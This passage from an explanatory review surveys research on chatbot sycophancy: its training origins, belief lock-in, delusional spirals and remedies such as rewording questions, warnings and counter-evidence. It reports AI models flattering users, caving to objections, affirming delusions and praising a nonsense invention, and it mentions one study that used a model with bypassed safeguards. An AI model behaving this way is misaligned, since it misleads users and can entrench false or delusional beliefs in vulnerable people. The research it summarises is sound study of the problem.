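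In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied when sycophancy appears during training, using three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage. A base model has only learned to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example conversations, and preference training teaches it which answers are better. The table gives the average sycophancy score across the three models.

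| Test | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Gives validating or uncritical advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in agreement with opinions, and nearly all of the increase in uncritical advice, came before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase came after it, in a stage that rewarded answers a computer could check rather than answers people liked. During that stage, the model OLMo 3 went from siding with the user's opinion 82% of the time to 94%.

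These results suggest that a model can become sycophantic without learning from user ratings. They don't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because none of the three models had learned from the daily reactions of ChatGPT's users.

Studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and found that every base model already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, especially if the suggestion came from a professor. Base models mostly did not give way when a user objected, but all the later versions did. By this account, Ruth's opening remark that she suspects gluten would sway a model at any stage of training, but "Are you sure?" would mainly sway one that had been through later training.

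That still conflicts with the first row of the table, where base models gave way most. The difference may be due to the objections used: Yang and colleagues used a series that included arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used an objection with no reasons. Base models are also hard to test in conversation because developers haven't yet trained them to hold one.

If much of a model's agreeableness comes from text and example conversations, the training loop depends less on ratings than it does in the usual account. But the examples could also sustain the loop. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models on responses written by people or existing models, so a new model might learn an older one's habit of agreeing.

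### Whether newer models agree more

Sycophancy has not clearly risen or fallen across models. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with users much less often than the older ChatGPT-3.5 and Davinci. The three newer models more often took a neutral position instead, which doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken user.

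Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, found that sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose and then fell. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score without special instructions rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. The best Gemini 3.0 model scored about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash across all the test conditions. A Gemini 3.0 model did most of the scoring, and the five people who checked it included Keough and three family members, so the exact figures deserve caution.

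Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models found no significant trend since 2024. An unchecked training loop that strengthened with each generation of models should have produced a rise, so this is evidence against one. The result is consistent with either a weak loop or a strong one that developers are counteracting.

Differences between current models are much larger than any trend. Across the 14 models in the Meta study, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%.

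Personal information about a user can increase a model's agreement without any change to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models seem to have responded to the match between the profile and the message.

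The models also agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. If Ruth grows more certain and makes clear that she doesn't want to hear about her lunches, she may get more agreement. The conversation and personal loops both depend on this step, where a firmer belief leads to a more agreeable answer. However, the open and closed users wrote different messages, and the study didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

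### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a loop across a whole population, using a mathematical model, a simulation and a large collection of real chats. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

In the mathematical model, many users try to estimate the same quantity. Each makes noisy observations and reports an estimate to an AI, which combines the reports and sends the result back. Users treat this result as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

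The outcome depends on a single product:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

Everyone eventually reaches the truth if the product is below 1, but they become certain of a wrong value if it is above 1. With 100 users, and with each side giving the other's reports a fifth of their stated weight, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 4. This threshold is similar to the limit of 1 on g for a single user.

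But the wrong value may be very close to the right one, because the users' errors are independent and a group of 100 would lock in something near the average of their early observations. Shared errors would be more dangerous, and the model doesn't include them. The researchers also note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so a large population may not cross the threshold.

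The simulation used 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano to play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy summarised everyone's opinions and presented itself as an authority. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. The simulated people had instructions on how far to trust the authority and received no outside evidence, so the result shows how lock-in could happen, but not how real people would behave.

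The real chats came from WildChat, a site that gave people access to ChatGPT models and recorded their conversations over a year. After removing automated use, the researchers measured how varied users' topics were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. By their main measure, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

The researchers also checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new model version. On the main measure, it turned downwards at all three switches they could test, which fits the idea that each version had absorbed users' views and then narrowed them further. But when they followed the most active 1% of users, only two of the six measures showed a significant effect, and the main one did not (p = 0.07).

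A narrower range of topics is also a poor measure of belief. A user could stop asking about religion and spend a month asking about bread without becoming more certain about either. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

Forecasts offer a better test because the outcomes eventually become known. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the AI models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with the users of Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. On 568 questions, the three models' errors were closely correlated, at 0.77 on average. A person who consults all three therefore gets advice that is much less independent than it seems.

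Spiro also found that the models' errors correlated at 0.87 with human errors from before ChatGPT, and concluded that the models inherited human biases. The correlation is based on average errors in only five subject areas, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). It also depends heavily on technology, where both people and models overestimated the chances of events by 25 percentage points. Without that category, which contained 16 questions from before ChatGPT, the correlation would be about 0.55.

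Spiro looked for influence in the other direction, from models to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because both were closer to what eventually happened. After allowing for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out such an effect.

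The timing weakens the result further. The "after" forecasts were the first ones recorded from February 2023 onward, but the models' answers came from systems such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so forecasters could not have consulted the models whose influence Spiro was measuring. Metaculus users were also more accurate than any of the three models, which makes them unlikely to copy a chatbot's mistakes.

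### Individual cases

The clearest examples of a loop in everyday use are accounts of long conversations that strengthened delusions. In *Technological folie à deux*, named after a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, Dohnány and colleagues argue that a vulnerable user and an agreeable chatbot can form a similar pair, with each building on the other's statements. Mehta and colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 people, which fit this description. Yang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI over cases involving delusions and deaths.

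*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes such a loop from Cheng's own experience. Cheng had written an elaborate set of instructions for a chatbot, including a file on Cheng's values and attachments, to help with self-control. Within 48 hours, Cheng was letting the chatbot make decisions and using its text to answer critics. Two people noticed the change without knowing the cause, and one of them, Song, became the paper's co-author. The episode ended after someone interrupted it and Cheng slept.

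Cheng has bipolar disorder and had been short of sleep, and the authors acknowledge that a hypomanic episode could explain some or all of what happened. Cheng's ability to reflect on the situation did not help much, since Cheng used it to defend the arrangement.

Such cases are evidence that the pattern occurs, but not of how often, because people tend to write up unusual events and rarely publish a report about a chatbot that talked them out of a bad idea.

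*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week of December 2025. It found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that such distortion had occurred in 0.048%. At 100 million conversations a day, the lower rate would mean 48,000 conversations with such signs daily.

Those figures don't measure how often feedback loops occur, because a chatbot can mislead someone who had no earlier belief on the subject, and a loop that builds over months may look harmless in any one conversation.

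### Influence and selection

Logs show what people asked and read, but seldom why their views differ from other people's. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that people who asked Grok to fact-check posts on X were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. If Grok's users also believed more right-leaning claims, Grok might have persuaded them, or they might have chosen it because they already held those beliefs.

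People also choose when to stop talking to a chatbot. Suppose 100 people ask one about gluten. Half are 60% sure that gluten makes them ill and half are 90% sure, so the average is 75%. If 25 of the less certain people lose interest and leave, the average among those who remain is 80%. Average certainty in the chat log would rise even though nobody had changed their mind.

Following the same people over time, as Qiu and colleagues did with their most active users, avoids this mistake, but this method can't rule out a third factor, such as a bad week, that affects both a person's beliefs and their questions.

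Some biases may leave no trace in a person's choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem mathematically. Qiu and He worked on both this paper and the lock-in study. A simulated user repeatedly chooses between options, sees whether each choice worked, and gradually favours whichever seems best. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

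Suppose a day without bread helps Ruth 40% of the time, but she mistakes a third of the failures for successes. Bread-free days will then seem to help 60% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓). If she misjudges other remedies in the same way, her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person for whom each remedy really works as often as it seems to work for Ruth. In the researchers' simulations, even 800 choices per user did not help a computer tell the two kinds of user apart.

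The proof covers a bias that stays the same whatever the user believes. Confirmation bias grows with belief, and Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect it from choices alone. They show that an observer could detect it by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a strongly biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulations, about 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two apart.

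The researchers consider this far too disruptive for real users and say that fabricating results should be off limits. They haven't tested the method on people. A chat log also contains more than Ruth's choices. She may tell the chatbot how her bread-free days went, but the same bias would affect her report.

Randomised tests avoid these problems, and companies can run them on their own users. OpenAI ran a small one before releasing the GPT-4o update, but it compared users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which would not show whether their beliefs had changed.

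## What weakens the loop?

The best-supported remedy is for the AI to give users good evidence against their belief, which often changes their minds. Warnings that AI makes mistakes have smaller and less consistent effects. Simple instructions can make a chatbot much less flattering, but most tests of these instructions measured the chatbot's answers rather than users' beliefs.

A remedy can weaken the loop by weakening any one link, because each round passes through all of them. If the strengths of the links multiply, halving any one of them halves g, the carry-over between rounds. If g falls from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, the loop adds a third to the first rise in Ruth's confidence instead of doubling it. But if g is only about 0.045, as the caffeine searches suggested, halving it reduces the total rise by only about 2%.

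### Rewording the question

Leung and Urminsky's broader answers compensated for narrow questions. *Ask don't tell* (2026) instead tested having the model rephrase a user's statement as a question before answering, so "Gluten makes me bloated" would become "Does gluten make me bloated?" This significantly reduced sycophancy and worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

Rewriting statements as questions takes little effort, and either a developer or a user can do it. But a rule that rewrites only statements would not change Ruth's original message, "Why does gluten make me bloated?", which was already a question and still assumed that gluten was to blame.

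According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, most answers in this research scored low for sycophancy to begin with. GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so changing models may also help. The scores depended more on the grader than on the model, so comparisons between studies with different graders are unreliable.

### Warning users that AI makes mistakes

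*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings using the invented disease from the researchers' earlier study. The fictitious AI was again wrong about every sample of one type and right about all the others. Participants classified 60 samples with its advice and then 25 without it. The table shows how often they misclassified samples of the type the AI got wrong.

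| Experiment | What participants read | With AI advice | After the advice stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third (243 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
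| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | The same warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

Warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones in every experiment, but only the second experiment showed a clear overall benefit (p = 0.005). In the first, the only significant difference between groups was in the second half of the advice phase, between people told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong and people told nothing. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the success rate, but the groups that read these two versions did not differ significantly.

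In the third experiment, the warning made little difference while the AI was giving advice. After the advice stopped, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never received advice, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias, but warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly when compared directly.

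Knowing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to stop people from following it. In the first experiment, participants who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups, but they also made the most errors on the problem samples.

The warnings did no visible harm on samples where the AI was right. This is weak evidence that warnings are harmless, because people could classify nearly all of those samples correctly without help. On a harder task, a warning might lead people to reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

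The researchers used an invented disease partly so that participants would have no earlier beliefs about it. Their results therefore concern automation bias, not selective trust. Ruth could apply a general warning selectively, remembering it when the chatbot mentions her lunches and forgetting it when it mentions bread. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, telling people that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party made them resist correct information about economics. Such a warning could strengthen the loop.

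### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have users record their own answer before they see the AI's. This should reduce deference, because users have to look at the evidence and will then notice when the AI disagrees with them. In Vicente and Matute's task, the advice appeared together with the sample, so participants could copy it without looking closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before accepting advice, can reduce overreliance on AI. The drawback is time, since users have to do the work themselves before they get any help.

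People who give their own answer first can still learn an AI's bias over many rounds. Glickman and Sharot's participants judged each array of faces before seeing the network's answer and still picked up its bias.

Committing to an answer first may also strengthen selective trust, though this is an inference rather than a research result. Once Ruth has typed "I think it's the bread", a chatbot that suggests large lunches are the cause contradicts her, and she might look for reasons to dismiss it. Suppose she would normally give any advice a weight of 0.5. If committing first lowers that weight to 0.3 for all advice, she becomes less deferential but no more selective. If it lowers the weight only for advice that contradicts her, she becomes more selective, because that advice influences her less while agreement influences her as much as before.

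The experiments on selective trust that recorded a first judgement can't test whether this step weakens the loop, because they had no comparison group that skipped it. A study by Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) on training people to deal with sycophancy has the same limitation. Its 60 participants began by ranking items in a survival puzzle on their own.

Asking people to consider the opposite question may avoid the problem, since it doesn't give them a position to defend. In Leung and Urminsky's caffeine study, doing so roughly halved the effect of a slanted search.

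### Telling the model to disagree

Keough tested whether an instruction could make Gemini models less sycophantic. The 350 test prompts included false premises, claims of authority and demands for praise. A model replied "You are a visionary" to a prompt in which a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow".

The models answered with no special instruction, with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, or with a longer procedure for checking the user's claims and stating whether they would agree before answering. The table shows average sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5.

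| Instruction | All prompts | Demands for praise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 3.27 |
| Short paragraph | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Longer procedure | 1.42 | – |

When users demanded praise, the short paragraph lowered the sycophancy score by 60.9%. The lowest possible score is 1, so that figure understates the change. Measured in points above that minimum, sycophancy fell from 2.27 to 0.28, or by about 88%. The short paragraph also worked better than the longer procedure in seven of the eight models. Keough suggests that a long procedure gives a model more opportunity to soften its refusals with validating language.

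The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human raters' scores (0.23), and scores from other companies' judges differed most for moderately sycophantic answers.

The audit also can't show whether the instruction makes models disagree too often. Agreeing was the wrong response to every prompt, so a model that objected to everything would have done well, even though a useful adviser also has to agree with users when they are right.

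The audit also didn't include any users, so it doesn't show whether the instruction changes what people believe. The closest evidence comes from Naveed and Fain's "objective" chatbot, which had a similar instruction. Fewer of its discussions ended in a more extreme opinion, but users rated it lower. The instruction will do little for users who leave for a more agreeable chatbot.

Some people also value the agreement itself. *LLM Sycophancy* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation sought out sycophantic answers as emotional support. The paper argues against removing sycophancy everywhere. But people can feel supported and still become more certain of something false, and those in distress may be most at risk.

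### Interrupting a delusional conversation

An instruction at the start of a long conversation may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of people who became highly confident in outlandish beliefs through long chatbot use.

Researchers usually test remedies for chatbot-reinforced delusions on simulated users, since encouraging delusions in real people would be unethical. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), for example, provides 16 scripted 12-turn conversations in which a user's delusion develops. An AI judge scores how far the chatbot confirms the delusion, helps with harmful plans or steers the user towards safety.

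Two small studies suggest that a correction has to be repeated to last. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them in Conversation* (Luthra, 2026), the chatbot received a single intervention partway through the conversation, such as an instruction to be honest or a warning that it had made the user more confident. It then challenged the simulated user, but went back to affirming the delusion within a few turns. A student poster by Chung tested reality-check prompts repeated throughout the conversation. These reduced confirmation of delusions by 47% across four models, and the benefit grew as the conversation went on.

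The models in Luthra's study correctly criticised the same claims when Luthra presented them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects, but did not test, that a chatbot's earlier validating replies outweigh a brief correction. This fits the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, where the chatbot's earlier messages did the most to sustain delusional content.

If that explanation is right, starting a new conversation should help, because it removes the earlier replies. Ruth could paste her theory into an empty chat and ask what is wrong with it. This would work less well if the chatbot's memory already listed her as sensitive to gluten. It should also help if the chatbot objects early, since a chatbot that tends to stay consistent would then build on its objection.

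A more targeted approach is to tell the chatbot when a user seems to be in trouble. *AI Psychosis* (2026) did this with simulated users modelled on real Reddit posters, giving the chatbot a score for how delusional the user's latest message sounded. A company doing this with real users would have to screen private messages for signs of delusion, and would sometimes misjudge them.

All of these tests measured what a chatbot wrote to a simulated user. A real person with a delusion might ignore a reality check, or take it as proof that the chatbot has joined a plot against them.

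### Giving people evidence against their belief

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it and responded to the evidence they found convincing. After three rounds, belief in the theory had fallen by 20% on average, according to *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories*, a summary of the study. The effect remained two months later, and the conversations also weakened beliefs the AI had not discussed. This is unusually strong evidence of a lasting change, because most of the experiments in earlier sections ended within a single session.

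*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two studies run within days of shootings, one after the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and one after the assassination of Charlie Kirk. In the Kirk study, talking with the model reduced belief slightly more among people who had believed the theory more strongly. Each extra point of initial belief went with an extra reduction of about 0.16 of a point (p = 0.035). Selective trust would lead us to expect the opposite, with the firmest believers the hardest to persuade. In the Trump study, initial belief made no detectable difference.

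Strong believers' views had more room to weaken, which could explain the Kirk result on its own, so this doesn't mean that strong believers are more open-minded. But neither study found the resistance that selective trust predicts.

Refuting a theory also doesn't necessarily persuade people of the alternative. The conversations about the Trump shooting did not increase trust in the official explanation. The researchers suggest that there may not yet have been a clear official explanation.

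The same openness can spread false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compared an AI arguing against conspiracy theories with one arguing for them, mainly using a model whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. On average, the AI raised belief about as much as it lowered it. But it shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. In one conversation about chemtrails, the standard version of GPT-4o brought a hesitant participant close to certainty. After a corrective conversation, that person believed the theory less than at the start.

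People do shift away from their existing beliefs when an answer contradicts them, so the answer's content matters as well as the bias they bring to it. Correcting the chatbot can therefore weaken the loop even for a biased user by giving them better evidence, much as Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates. Worse evidence can also start a loop in someone who had no strong view.

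It is harder to get the evidence to people who haven't asked for it. In these experiments, the researchers chose what the AI argued, but at home Ruth chooses the chatbot, words the question and decides when to stop reading. She may well choose a chatbot that shares her leanings, as most liberals and conservatives did in the study by He and colleagues.

Opposing arguments may also work less well on policy questions than on conspiracy theories. In Sharma and colleagues' study, for example, a chatbot that challenged people's views did not significantly change their attitudes. A conspiracy theory usually depends on factual claims that an AI can answer one at a time, whereas a view on student debt also depends on what a person thinks is fair.
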